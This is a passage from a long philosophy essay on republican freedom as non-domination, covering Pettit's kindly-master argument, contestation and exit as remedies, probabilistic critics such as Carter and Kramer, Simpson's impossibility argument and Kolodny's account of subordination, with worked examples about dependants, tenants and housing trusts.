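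The control test fits the objection to the kindly master best, because the complaint was about living by somebody else's will, and only this test lets Clara live by her own. It is also the hardest test to satisfy. Clara has only one guardian to control, but a single citizen among millions does not control the state in any ordinary sense. Pettit replies that citizens can share control equally. Critics point out that a fair share is a moral notion, which his definition was supposed to do without. It is also unclear how the test would apply to a baby, who cannot give instructions.

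### Why kindness cannot be a check

Under any of the three tests, the protector's good nature does not count as a check. In a 2012 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit demanded external checks that remove the option of interfering, replace it, or put it "cognitively off the menu". He accepted an internal condition only if it disabled the powerful person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. George would lack the power to stop Clara's money if a severe phobia made him unable to sign the letter stopping it, but he still has that power if he is merely too fond of her to sign.

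Pettit's argument that a powerful person's fondness does not make a dependent free builds on Berlin's objection to Hobbes. Berlin argued that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires every option to be open, including those a person does not want. Pettit adds that the options must be open whatever anyone else wants.

1. A prisoner cannot free himself by learning to want only what the prison allows.
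2. So freedom cannot depend on what the person himself happens to want.
3. A dependent cannot free himself by flattering his protector into leaving him alone.
4. So freedom cannot depend on what the protector happens to want either.
5. A protector's goodwill is a matter of what he happens to want.
6. So his goodwill cannot make the dependent free, whether the dependent won it by flattery or was simply lucky.

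The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates step 3 with a slave who comes to understand his master's psychology, keeps on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to say that this slave becomes freer as his understanding improves. One of Pettit's favourite modern cases is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her, and she gets money out of him by coaxing, teasing and acting like the little songbird he calls her. She gets much of what she asks for, but Pettit thinks it would be odd to call her free for that reason.

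### Is it freedom that the flatterer loses?

The argument about flattery is weaker than the argument about prison. A contented prisoner is still locked in, but a slave who flatters his master successfully really can do things he couldn't do before. Talking can even make someone free, since a slave who charms his master into signing his release is free once it takes effect. A slave who only charms his way to an easier life differs from him because the master still has power over him. But whether a power that nobody uses makes people unfree is the very point in dispute, so step 3 will persuade only readers who already share the republican intuition. It does show other readers that their view commits them to saying that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at flattery, which is awkward to accept.

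Someone who equates freedom with non-interference can also explain what is wrong with Nora's position. If Torvald would stop the money whenever she spoke her mind, she cannot both speak her mind and have the money. Pettit mentions contemporary critics who reason this way, counting a penalty as a loss of overall freedom because a person cannot take the penalised option and escape the penalty. On this view, Nora is less free because of what Torvald would actually do. She also loses other things, including time, sincerity and some self-respect, which may matter more to her than the money but are not obviously losses of freedom.

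If George would go on paying however rude Clara was to him, she has no need to flatter him and bears none of the burdens of flattery. A republican can then object only to the power itself, and that objection depends on treating goodwill that comes by luck like goodwill that comes by flattery, as in step 6. Those who think the burdens of flattery were the whole problem will reject that step.

Pettit does better against the old complaint, which goes back to Paley, that non-domination is just another name for being safe from interference. In 1997 he pointed out that interference can be made unlikely in different ways, and that republicans care which is used. Improving a master's character makes his slaves safer, and in earlier centuries a genre of advice books for princes tried to protect subjects in the same way. Republicans want to make him less of a master, either by curbing his power or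 by reducing his slaves' dependence on him. This reply shows that non-domination differs from safety, but not that the difference is one of freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to supply that missing step with the example of a colony whose imperial government mostly ignores it. The colonists rebel and win, and their new government then passes more laws than the empire ever did. The entry suggests that they have surely gained political liberty, even though they now face more interference. Many readers will agree, but a critic can still say that the colonists have gained self-government, which is not the same thing as freedom even if people value it as highly.

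### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Taken literally, the definition of domination covers many trivial cases. A stranger who is nearer to the last free seat in a café has unchecked power over whether you sit there. Pettit thinks any such power may matter to some degree, but he makes the serious complaint, that someone is not a free person, only about power over the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking one's mind, practising a religion, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs, and owning and trading property. George's power over what Clara studies is therefore a serious matter, unlike his habit of choosing the restaurant on her birthday.

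Pettit counts a choice as a basic liberty only if everybody can make it at the same time and it is still worth having when many people do. The first condition rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes, and the second rules out addressing an assembled audience whenever one wishes. He leaves the exact list of basic liberties to each society's laws and customs, because the choices people need now differ from those a Roman citizen needed. But the list must be the same for everyone and include every choice that the society could protect for all. These two requirements are meant to stop a society that disapproves of women working from leaving out the choice of a job.

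Pettit developed the eyeball test after his 1997 book to settle how many choices a society must protect and how well. A person fails it only if somebody's power to interfere gives them good reason for fear or deference. Clara may hang on George's every word because she loves him or is timid by nature, and still pass. But a defiant woman who fears nobody fails if her husband has Torvald's legal powers. The test can also allow large differences in wealth. All citizens may be equally secure in their freedom to travel, although only a few of them have chauffeurs.

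The eyeball test depends on what counts as a "good reason" for fear. If it means a real chance of harm, a dependent whose protector is certain to stay kind has none, so she passes the test even though he dominates her by Pettit's definition. Pettit now says that another agent's power is a reason for concern in itself, however unlikely the agent is to use it. This makes the test consistent with the definition, but the test then cannot persuade anyone who doubts the definition, because a doubter will not accept that a dependent has good reason to be wary of a reliably kind protector.

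Pettit allows that the protection does not always have to be legal, since social norms or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised may be enough to stop rich people from using some of their powers. But disgrace would restrain George only if he cared what the neighbours thought, so it too works through his motives. A republican can answer that there is a real difference, because the neighbours will shun him whether or not he is fond of Clara. Still, this reliance on his motives makes the line between external checks and good character less sharp than the strict wording of 2012 suggests.

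### Domination in degrees

According to Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Pettit uses two notions of freedom. On one, a person is simply free or unfree, and on the other, freedom comes in degrees. This answers the frequent accusation that republicans treat everyone as either a free person or a slave. The eyeball test connects the two notions by setting a level of protection at which someone counts as a free person. Two people can both be above that level although one has more options or more money, and people below it can be nearer to it or further from it.

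Pettit lists five ways in which domination in a single choice can vary. The power may be lasting, like an employer's, or a matter of momentary luck, like a burglar's. Its holder may or may not use it. He may be able to remove an option, or only to penalize it, heavily or lightly. He may face few obstacles or several, and he may find interfering more or less appealing. If George had to give six months' notice and pay a fine before stopping Clara's money, he would dominate her less than he does now.

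Pettit says that a person's ability to interfere may vary with the last item on the list, how congenial he finds intrusion, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. George hates to intrude, so he would apparently dominate Clara a little less than a colder guardian with the same powers, and his kindness would make her slightly freer after all. Yet Lovett wrote in 2010 that self-restraint by the powerful does not even reduce domination, and Pettit's own 2012 rule made an exception only for conditions that disable. The two positions are compatible if distaste counts only when it is strong enough to make interfering difficult, and not when it merely makes a person disinclined to try. The theory would then depend heavily on the distinction between finding it very hard to interfere and having no wish to.

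## Contestation and exit as remedies

A republican who objects to George's power over Clara still wants her rent paid. The remedy therefore has to keep the money coming without letting George stop it at will. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit sketched three strategies for doing this.

### Protect, regulate, empower

On Pettit's account, one person can dominate another because he has more of some resource, such as money, muscle or legal authority, or is readier to use it. A society can correct the imbalance by protecting the weak against the resources of the strong, regulating how the strong use their resources, or giving the weak new ones.

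Protection comes mainly from the criminal law, which deters people from interfering and makes the victim's standing clear to everyone. A law against threatening a relative with homelessness might protect Clara. Pettit's examples of regulation range from elections and the separation of powers to rules against unfair dismissal and monopoly. A similar rule might require George to keep paying unless a court agreed that he had good cause to stop. Empowerment comes largely from the welfare state, through schooling, public transport, health insurance and legal aid. Pettit argues that anyone who falls ill is at the doctor's mercy unless insurance or a public service covers the treatment. A student grant would likewise keep Clara from being at George's mercy, even if his legal powers stayed the same.

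Pettit treats the best mixture of measures as an empirical question, and warns that some measures backfire. For example, a police force powerful enough to stop all private bullying might be a worse bully itself. He also expects unions, women's groups, neighbours and market competition to help considerably.

In 1996 Pettit held that if two people each have some power over the other, neither dominates, because neither can interfere with impunity. A year later he was less convinced. As the political theorist Robert Taylor explains in *Exit Left* (2017), Pettit worried that a balance of threats reduces arbitrary interference but never ends it.

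### Contestation, step by step

Contestation is mostly a form of regulation. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), Pettit argued that democracy needs contestation as well as elections, since few people would call a country democratic if it had clean elections but no viable opposition or independent judiciary. Dependents seldom elect their protector, so they have even more need to be able to challenge particular decisions.

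Tom O'Shea (2019), in *Are Workers Dominated?*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that employers can cancel workers' liberties "without justification, notice, process, or appeal". Workers need all four of these to contest an employer's decision.

Suppose Ruth rents a flat from a small housing trust and earns part of her living by altering clothes there. The director, Mrs Okafor, is conscientious and fond of her tenants. She decides that Ruth's customers should no longer come to the building.

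Ruth can't contest a decision unless she knows it has been made. According to a handout on democracy from Colorado State University (2025), the rule of law requires governments to publish their laws, and contestation depends on freedom of information. If the trust is responsible for giving notice, it can also determine what counts as a decision. Mrs Okafor wants to spare Ruth an upsetting letter, so instead of writing, she asks the caretaker to stop letting strangers in at the side door. Ruth notices that business is slow but doesn't know that a decision has been made.

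Suppose Ruth finds out and asks why. The handout also requires people who make or apply the law to explain their decisions in public terms. Ruth needs an explanation specific enough to be proved wrong. If Mrs Okafor says that customers' cars blocked the fire exit on three Saturdays, Ruth can check the dates and perhaps show that the cars belonged to a neighbour's builders. She can't check a statement that Mrs Okafor has to think of the whole community. Because the trust chooses which reasons to give, it can always give vague ones, sometimes out of tact. It also keeps the only log of what happened at the fire exit.

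Ruth also needs a way to complain that she can start herself, can afford, and can use without putting anything else at risk. Under the trust's own procedure, complaints go to Mrs Okafor, who decides which ones deserve the trustees' time. She may well forward every one. But Mrs Okafor also approves new boilers, and Ruth needs one before the winter, so complaining could put it at risk. O'Shea makes a similar point about employment law, which workers often cannot enforce where few of them have a union and the employer can retaliate. Legal aid would help Ruth, as would a rule letting a tenants' association complain for her.

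Finally, someone has to be able to reverse the decision whether or not Mrs Okafor agrees. If she appoints the members of the trust's review panel and can ignore their findings, Ruth wins only when Mrs Okafor lets her, even though the panel may be fair-minded and find for the tenant nine times out of ten. An outside tribunal that can order the trust to admit the customers would change that. Pettit applies the same standard to judges, who can have discretion over sentences without dominating anyone if appeals and reviews expose them to sanctions for abusing it.

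All four steps have to work, because even the best tribunal can't help Ruth if she thinks her customers have simply lost interest.

Mrs Okafor's character has some relevance here. In 1996 Pettit allowed that a powerful person dominates somewhat less if he accepts a code of honour and accepts that others may rebuke him for breaking it, because people can then hold him to it. Pettit did not allow this for someone who merely has harmless inclinations. His later demand for external checks is stricter, but even in the 1996 view, openness to challenge is what reduces the domination. The reduction must be small if the rebuke has no consequences for the powerful person.

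Contestation may also have to cover acts of kindness. In a footnote, Pettit considers an official whose harmful decisions are all open to appeal but who can show mercy at will. One argument for making the mercy contestable too is that the official would otherwise be rather like a dominator, able to do good arbitrarily, though not harm. If Mrs Okafor can let a tenant off a month's rent whenever she likes, everyone in the building has a reason to stay on good terms with her. The tenant she favours is unlikely to complain, so the other tenants would need the right to ask for her reasons.

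### Exit, from Hirschman to Taylor

A tenant who can easily move has less need of a procedure for contesting the landlord's decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which managers learn that their organisation is failing. Some members leave, which he called exit, and others complain to the management or to anyone who will listen, which he called voice. Voice is broader than contestation because it includes complaints that nobody has to answer.

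Hirschman thought economists overrated exit, while in politics people too often condemned it as desertion or treason. He teased Milton Friedman for treating withdrawal from a bad school as the direct way to express a low opinion of it, suggesting that stating the opinion would be more direct.

Hirschman studied how failing organisations recover. Taylor applied Hirschman's ideas to domination, arguing that republicans had relied too heavily on voice. Taylor also drew on Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. In *Commercial Republicanism* (2024), Taylor defines his tradition as the idea that a properly structured commercial society can minimise domination by the state and by fellow citizens.

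Taylor's argument starts from Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. Taylor imagines that she could instead choose among many people who offer to hold keys, at various prices, and drop any who proved careless or unreliable. She would hardly need to give instructions, because bad keyholders would lose their customers. She might not even need to leave, because Bob has a reason to listen to her if he knows that she can. Hirschman likewise argued that voice works best when backed by a credible threat of exit.

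A dependent's threat to leave is credible only if the dependent has the means to leave. A legal right to divorce does little for a wife who has no money and nowhere safe to go, so Taylor wants shelters, restraining orders, an equal share of the couple's property and job training. For workers, he proposes relocation vouchers, capital grants, strict competition law and perhaps an unconditional basic income.

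Taylor thinks such measures are usually safer than helping dependents contest decisions directly. Workplace inspectors need discretion, which they could use to extract bribes or pursue vendettas, and on republican principles the ability to abuse power is already domination. This is a good argument against inspectors who can enter and fine as they please, but a weaker one against a tribunal that can only reverse decisions a tenant brings to it and whose own rulings can be appealed. Taylor concedes that his policies also need officials with discretion, since someone has to decide which monopolies to prosecute and who qualifies for benefits.

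### How much protection exit gives

Suppose Ruth's flat, with repairs and other services, is worth 100 a month to her after rent, and the best alternative is worth 70. Moving would cost her 60, or 5 a month spread over a year, so leaving is worth 65 a month to her over that year. The trust could therefore treat her worse, cutting the value of what it gives her from 100 to 65 a month, before she would gain anything by leaving.

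The calculation is:

floor = value of the best alternative − (cost of moving ÷ number of months)

| Situation | Best alternative | Monthly cost of moving | Floor | How much the trust can take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 70 | 60 ÷ 12 = 5 | 65 | 35 |
| Moving costs only 12 | 70 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 69 | 31 |
| A better flat becomes available | 95 | 60 ÷ 12 = 5 | 90 | 10 |
| Both changes | 95 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 94 | 6 |

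Exit thus secures only the value of the next best option, minus the cost of moving. In this example, making the move 80 per cent cheaper raises that floor by just 4, because the alternative is still a poor flat, while a better flat raises it by 25. Cheaper moving would matter more if moving were very expensive to begin with. A cost of 360, for instance, would lower the original floor to 40.

The floor also depends on how long Ruth can wait to recover the cost. If she had to borrow the 60 and repay it within three months, moving would cost her 20 a month and the floor during those months would be 50. A richer neighbour with the same flat and the same alternative would still have a floor of 65. If nobody would lend Ruth the money, she could not leave, so the floor would not protect her. This supports Taylor's insistence on giving people the means to leave as well as the right.

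Mrs Okafor doesn't want to take anything from Ruth, who still receives the full 100. A republican would say that Ruth depends on Mrs Okafor's goodwill for 35 of it. Ruth's ability to leave limits her total loss, but it protects no particular liberty, because the trust could choose which 35 to take. Suppose seeing customers at home accounts for 20 of the 100. If the trust forbids it, the flat is still worth 80, well above the floor, so Ruth will stay and give up the work.

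The floor reaches 100 only if an equally good flat is available and moving costs nothing. This is roughly Taylor's ideal of perfect competition, in which nobody has market power to abuse. He admits that real markets rarely come close to this ideal, but points out that real governments also fall short of the rule of law.

### Are workers who may resign still dominated?

Republicans have argued most about exit in the case of employment. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, whom O'Shea discusses, claimed that a firm has no more authority over its workers than parties to any ordinary market contract have over each other. It can stop dealing with a worker, much as a shopper can change grocers.

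Pettit's view of well-functioning labour markets is fairly close to this. A worker whose employer treats him arbitrarily can go elsewhere, so he is not at the mercy of any particular master, and an employer who declines to offer someone a job has only failed to add an option. Pettit makes exceptions for blacklists, for monopolies and for workers who would otherwise be destitute. Taylor goes further and infers that under real competition even dismissal is not arbitrary interference. He compares a worker who accepts a manager's discretion to a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The diner can eat elsewhere, and the chef must still serve him sushi. But a meal lasts an hour or two, whereas a worker may spend years under the same manager and build a life around the job.

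O'Shea argues that neither signing a contract nor being free to end it rules out domination. People have willingly sold themselves into slavery in return for food or protection, and their consent did not limit their masters' power. Resigning can also mean a period without pay, some loss of status, and a new workplace where inexperience makes the worker easier to bully. An employer can use these drawbacks as leverage to shorten breaks or demand more work in the same time, just as the trust could take part of Ruth's 35.

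They also disagree about what counts as interference. For Pettit, whether someone has worsened a person's options depends on what is normal in the local culture. O'Shea illustrates the difficulty with the film *Two Days, One Night* (2014), in which a boss insists that he isn't laying a man off, only declining to renew his contract, and Sandra, one of his workers, says it is the same thing. If insecure contracts became normal everywhere, the boss would be right by Pettit's test, even if employers had made them normal.

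O'Shea therefore drops interference from the definition. On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that he can arbitrarily determine whether the other has what she needs to function as an equal citizen, such as food, housing, medical care, respect and a political voice. The manager of the only homeless shelter in town dominates the people who ask for a bed, even if turning them away would be normal. A wealthy lawyer who flatters her seniors in the hope of a partnership is not dominated, although O'Shea thinks that kind of dependence is often objectionable in some way.

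His definition also covers people who can leave any employer but cannot do without one. Alex Gourevitch, a historian of the nineteenth-century American labour movement, calls their position structural domination. O'Shea quotes the writer Ivor Southwood, who compares such workers to a prisoner with keys to identical cells. A good alternative in the calculation above would not help them, because every alternative would come with the same kind of boss. This goes beyond Pettit's 1996 account, which ruled out domination by a mere system. O'Shea attributes the power to all employers together, even if they never coordinate.

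Taylor answers that a basic income or a grant of capital would let workers leave wage labour altogether. Pettit, too, has called an unconditional basic wage the most effective protection available, ahead of strong unions. Gourevitch objects that being able to leave gives no say to workers who stay. Although O'Shea criticises the labour market, he accepts that even the only employer in town could not dominate people who had secure access to everything an equal citizen needs. He and Taylor therefore disagree largely about how generous the fallback would have to be, and few existing welfare systems would meet O'Shea's standard.

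### When leaving weakens those who stay

Exit can also weaken contestation. Hirschman's best-known example is a public school in decline. The parents who care most about education, who also tend to be richer, are the first to move their children to private schools. Their departure puts little pressure on the public school, which is not funded by fees, and the remaining families lose the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. Similarly, the retired solicitor who drafts everyone's complaints in Ruth's building can afford to move at short notice, which would leave the other residents without that help.

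Taylor accepts this but thinks the damage is greatest when only some people can leave. He argues that as exit gets easier, the most vulnerable at first become less secure, because their better-off allies leave. They become more secure again once exit is easy enough for them to leave too, or to threaten to. So he would subsidise exit for the most vulnerable, for example with larger school vouchers for poor families. He also does not think keeping everyone in public schools is a realistic alternative, since American parents have a constitutional right to use private ones.

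A partial reform could therefore leave the most vulnerable worse off than no reform. Taylor recognises this risk in labour policy, where curbing unions without also curbing collusion among employers may leave workers weaker. Such collusion occurs even in industries with several large employers. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit one another's staff, which made resignation a weaker threat for their engineers than it appeared. Some dependents also could not leave even with a subsidy, and some of these cannot contest a decision either.

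Exit often depends on a forum that can hear evidence of collusion or order the trust to return Ruth's deposit. Rules that let people take their records with them, such as data portability rules for users of AI services, also need someone to enforce them. Where exit is not available, Taylor accepts contestation as second best. He gives the example of farmworkers who are in California illegally and might be afraid to apply for a voucher to help them move. A union could do more for them than the voucher.

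Contestation needs exit too, because winning a case against a protector can make it unpleasant to go on living with them. A tribunal could restore Ruth's right to see customers, which she could not have secured by threatening to leave. If Mrs Okafor then became cold towards her and the repairs stopped, Ruth could move to the other flat. Having that option lets her complain about the side door with less worry that her boiler will go unrepaired.

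## Does power that will not be misused reduce freedom?

Tribunals and relocation grants cost money, and a formal complaint can sour a relationship that was working well. If a protector is certain never to misuse his power, a dependent might ask what she would gain from these safeguards. Republicans answer that they would make her free, while philosophers who measure freedom by what other people do, or probably will do, answer that she is free already.

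### Freedom as a matter of probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer developed this second answer in books and papers published between 1999 and 2008. Both defend negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. According to Boccacci's *Domination and Freedom* (2023), they think a person's overall freedom depends on two things besides the number of actions open to her.

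One reason that power can reduce freedom even when it isn't being misused is that it might be misused later. A woman either is or isn't free to leave the house now, but her freedom to leave next Tuesday is a matter of probability. Her overall freedom includes her possible future actions, each weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent it. A master who leaves his slave alone now but might interfere next week therefore makes the slave less free today.

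A person's freedom also depends on which actions she can perform together. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. Kramer applies this to a slave whose frankness would enrage his kindly master.

Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with republicans that a kindly master makes nearly all of his slaves less free. They disagree with republicans about the rare master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did. The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin illustrated this disagreement with a simple example. Tania stands in front of the lift's call button in Sue's building, in a country with no working law, and is strong enough to stop Sue from pressing it. She steps aside whenever Sue approaches and always will. Republicans think Sue would be freer if Tania did not exist, while Carter and Kramer think it would make no difference, because Sue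 can do exactly the same things either way.

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argue similarly in *Freedom from Fear* (2007) that people's freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) cites Pettit's 2008 reply for the argument that a dependent cannot free himself by flattery, and for the point that probability does matter when nobody has the power yet. A dangerous organisation that has not yet formed affects people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to form.

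Pettit counts the probability that a dominator will appear but ignores the probability that an existing one will act. This looks inconsistent, but he defends the difference in *Domination and Subordination*. A neighbour who has a key to your house can walk in, while one who has no key but might find one can't yet do so. In either case you have reason to worry in proportion to the risk. But if he has the key, you have a further reason to worry because you are already in his power, however unlikely he is to use it.

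Pettit's distinction is real, and it answers the complaint that republicans worry about imaginary worlds, since it is a fact about the actual world that the neighbour has the key. But Carter and Kramer do not dispute that fact. They deny that it makes you less free if he is certain not to use the key, and the distinction gives them no new reason to think otherwise.

### The gentle giant

Kramer invented a case in which the risk of misuse is practically zero. A giant, far stronger and cleverer than anyone else, is born in a village. He could make everyone obey him, but he loathes the idea of interfering with people, so he moves to distant hills to avoid them and spends his time foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer accepts that the giant dominates the villagers but denies that this makes them any less free.

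A republican who says the giant reduces the villagers' freedom can qualify that claim a little. Pettit allows that domination lessens as interference becomes harder, so the giant dominates the villagers less from the distant hills than he would from the village square. But he could walk back whenever he liked, so on the republican definition the villagers have still lost some freedom because of him, even though he lives as a hermit and they may never see him again. Most people find this much harder to believe than the same claim about a slave.

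The two cases differ in more than the probability of interference, however. The kindly master lives with his slave, profits from his work and has legal power over him, while the giant wants nothing from anybody. A fairer test would put the giant back in the square, where the villagers pass him every morning, and keep the chance of interference at zero. Some people will now feel that the villagers have lost something, but it may be only ease of mind rather than freedom, because a villager who understood how harmless the giant was would have no reason to be wary of him.

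Carter and Kramer's view also faces awkward cases. Boccacci takes two from a 2011 paper by the philosopher Michael Harbour. People used to say that Mussolini made the trains run on time. If he did, some Italians may have been able to do more under his dictatorship than after it. Harbour also imagines a slave whose master rarely asks for her services and gives her plenty to live on. She has no skills and would be destitute if he released her. Since poverty would close off many of her options, Carter and Kramer have to say that she is freer as a slave.

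Boccacci accepts their way of measuring freedom but argues that domination also makes a given amount of freedom less valuable, for example by making planning difficult. He imagines a slave who can have lunch now and coffee later, or the reverse. Lunch is worth 5 to her now and 10 later, while coffee is worth 7 now and 15 later, so lunch first is better, with a total of 20 rather than 17. But her master may claim the later hour. If the chance that he will leave it free is q, lunch first is worth 5 + 15q and coffee first is worth 7 + 10q. She should have coffee first if q is below 0.4, so if she misjudges her master, she may choose the wrong order.

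A perfectly predictable master would not cause this problem, but another of Boccacci's arguments applies even to him. Boccacci says basic liberties are valuable partly because they help to make someone a free citizen, and a slave's liberties can't do this however many her master allows her. He agrees with republicans that the slave loses her standing even under a perfect master, and objects only to their calling this a reduction in freedom.

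### Two protectors compared

Suppose two housing trusts, A and B, each have 10,000 tenants. Nobody can overrule A, but its director is scrupulous and has a 0.001 probability of wrongly evicting a given tenant in a year. B's director is more often careless or spiteful and has a 0.05 probability of wrongly ordering a given tenant out in a year. An independent panel reviews his orders before they take effect and reverses nine in ten of the wrongful ones.

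The chance that a tenant wrongly loses her home is the chance that the director tries to evict her, multiplied by the chance that nothing stops him.

| | Chance that the director tries | Chance that nothing stops him | Chance of wrongful eviction | Wrongful evictions a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protector A | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Protector B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 50 |

A's tenants are freer if freedom depends on the chance of wrongful eviction, but a republican considers the chance that nothing stops the director and concludes that B's tenants are freer. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that republicans do not object to probability as such. They want people to have the highest possible chance of escaping interference if the protector turns hostile, however unlikely he is to do so. That chance is 0.9 for B's tenants and zero for A's.

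The republican ranking does not take into account that B wrongly evicts fifty households and A only ten, or that another 450 of B's tenants keep their homes only after a frightening wait for the panel. If B's director became ten times worse and tried to evict half his tenants, he would wrongly evict 500 households a year, but the panel would still be stopping nine attempts in ten. Republicans can reply that freedom is not the only thing that matters, and that a panel which misses one case in ten is not good enough. Both replies are reasonable, but republicans who give them concede that a tenant choosing between the two trusts might sensibly choose A.

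The probability ranking does not show that A's low figure depends on its current director. If the trusts exchanged directors, the chance of wrongful eviction would rise to 0.05 at A and fall to 0.0001 at B. A's tenants would become fifty times as likely to lose their homes because of an appointment in which they had no say.

The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the estimated probability. Suppose 0.001 describes only the present director, and either trust might get a successor who wants to evict everyone. He would evict all 10,000 of A's tenants but only 1,000 of B's. If the chance of having such a director in a given year is h, A can expect 10(1 − h) + 10,000h wrongful evictions and B can expect 50(1 − h) + 1,000h. These are equal when h is about 0.0044, or one in 226. If the risk is any higher, B's tenants are safer even by the probability measure. Someone could reply that 0.001 already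 allows for bad successors. But then the chance of getting one can't be more than one in a thousand, and twenty years of kindness is far too little evidence for that.

The average can also be low when every tenant is under threat. Suppose the ten tenants A evicts each year are the only ten who criticised it in public. The average is still 0.001, but no tenant can criticise the trust in public and keep her home. Carter and Kramer would count this as a loss of freedom for all 10,000, including those who never wanted to complain, because each of them lacks that combination of options. So they would rank A's tenants as freer only if A's restraint didn't depend on how the tenants behaved.

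Together, these points explain most of the appeal of B's panel without relying on the republican definition of freedom. The definition matters only when the estimate is certain and A would stay kind whatever its tenants did.

### Simpson's argument that nobody could be free

These critics accept that people could have what republicans call freedom, even if it should be called something else. Simpson argues that nobody could have it. He starts from Pettit's account, in which the state can protect citizens from one another without dominating them because the people check it by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so this power must belong to many people acting together. Simpson thinks that a group able to overthrow a government could also overpower any one of its members.

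Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do it alone. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the other two kindly refuse to help. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, since he would suffer if either changed her mind. In the other version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he would still be wise to stay on good terms with his masters, and because only their characters, which Pettit does not accept as a check, hold them back.

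A republican could reply that domination requires a single agent whose change of mind would be enough, and the second version has none. But by that standard the people would have no power over the state, because no single citizen's change of mind is enough to check it. Simpson also points out that people can have a power together that none of them has alone, as when three officials must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear missile.

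So Simpson presents republicans with a dilemma. If people who have not yet joined forces already have the power they would have together, everyone is dominated by the groups that could overpower them. If they don't, nobody checks the state, and the state dominates everyone. Either way, even kings and generals are dominated. Even in a society of saints nobody would be free, since only their goodness would restrain them.

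Simpson concludes that republicans should stop insisting on external checks and admit that people's freedom depends partly on the civic virtue of others. If he is right, the objection to the kindly master is harder to defend, because republicans who accept that a citizen's freedom depends partly on the goodness of her neighbours need a new reason to deny that a master's goodness can contribute to his slave's freedom.

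### Lovett and Pettit's reply

Lovett and Pettit accept most of this argument, including the claim that self-restraint is not a check. They deny that people who might join forces already have the power to act together.

Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them want to, they can't act as a pair until each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent neighbourhood, sounding out a stranger about an assault is risky. Until they overcome these obstacles, the two are only a potential team. If they had the shared awareness and the plan, and lacked only the wish, they would be a "capable team" and would dominate her even if they never attacked.

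Some groups do meet these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe a café in the American South early in the twentieth century, where every white customer knows that if one of them orders a Black customer to leave, the rest will support it. The white customers dominate the Black customer even before any of them gives that order.

Lovett and Pettit think that in a healthy democracy the people can act together against a government that abuses the constitution, because protesters can expect support and civic groups are ready to organise it. They think the people can't act together in this way against a citizen picked at random, because anyone who proposed persecuting her would expect condemnation. In 2026 Pettit compared a town council, which can devise a plan for whatever comes up, with the lifesavers it hires, who have set plans for a few emergencies. He thinks the people resemble the lifesavers,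 because they have set ways to vote, sue and protest but none to torment one person.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the people wouldn't need a plan of their own, because they could stop checking the state and let it do the tormenting. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state does not give them a plan to stop checking it. They may not need a plan to stop, since each citizen can lose interest separately. But the state would then have unchecked power, which republicans already object to.

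The reply refutes Simpson's claim that domination is inescapable, but it is less convincing about his example of the three masters. If they live in the same house, one conversation could make them a team with power over the slave. Lovett and Pettit admit that he may have good reason to fear them before then. They attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will acquire this power, and say that he is not yet dominated. On their view, the conversation would make him unfree even if all three masters remained as kind as before.

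Simpson is also partly right about virtue. The external check on a would-be persecutor is other people's readiness to condemn him. In the café, where people were ready to support him instead, ordinary customers were a capable team. So a citizen's freedom does depend on a good deal of decency in the people around her, but it need not depend on the decency of any particular one of them. Republicans can use this to distinguish her from the slave, since one man's change of heart would be enough to ruin the slave, while many people would have to turn against the citizen and find out that the others had too. Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust*, the same year (2019).

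### Kolodny on being ranked below someone

Kolodny thinks that republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against being "set beneath" another person in a social hierarchy. On this account, having a kindly master is wrong because he ranks above you. Kolodny calls this subordination and suggests that we resent it because we inherited a concern with rank from other social animals.

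Kolodny thinks one person can rank above another by having power over him, by having more power over third parties, or by receiving more respect for no good reason. The difference amounts to subordination only if it shows in how the two relate. The superior may use his power or welcome it, for instance by accepting gifts meant to placate him. The inferior may submit, by being afraid or feeling grateful for lenient treatment. Kolodny objects much less to differences that are brief, narrow or easy to escape, such as a driving examiner's power over a candidate, which lasts only about forty minutes.

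This explains why the gentle giant seems harmless. He neither uses nor welcomes his power and nobody bows to him, so the villagers are not his inferiors in any way that matters. It also explains why the ordinary slave of a kindly master has grounds for complaint, because he steps aside for his master and thanks him for small favours.

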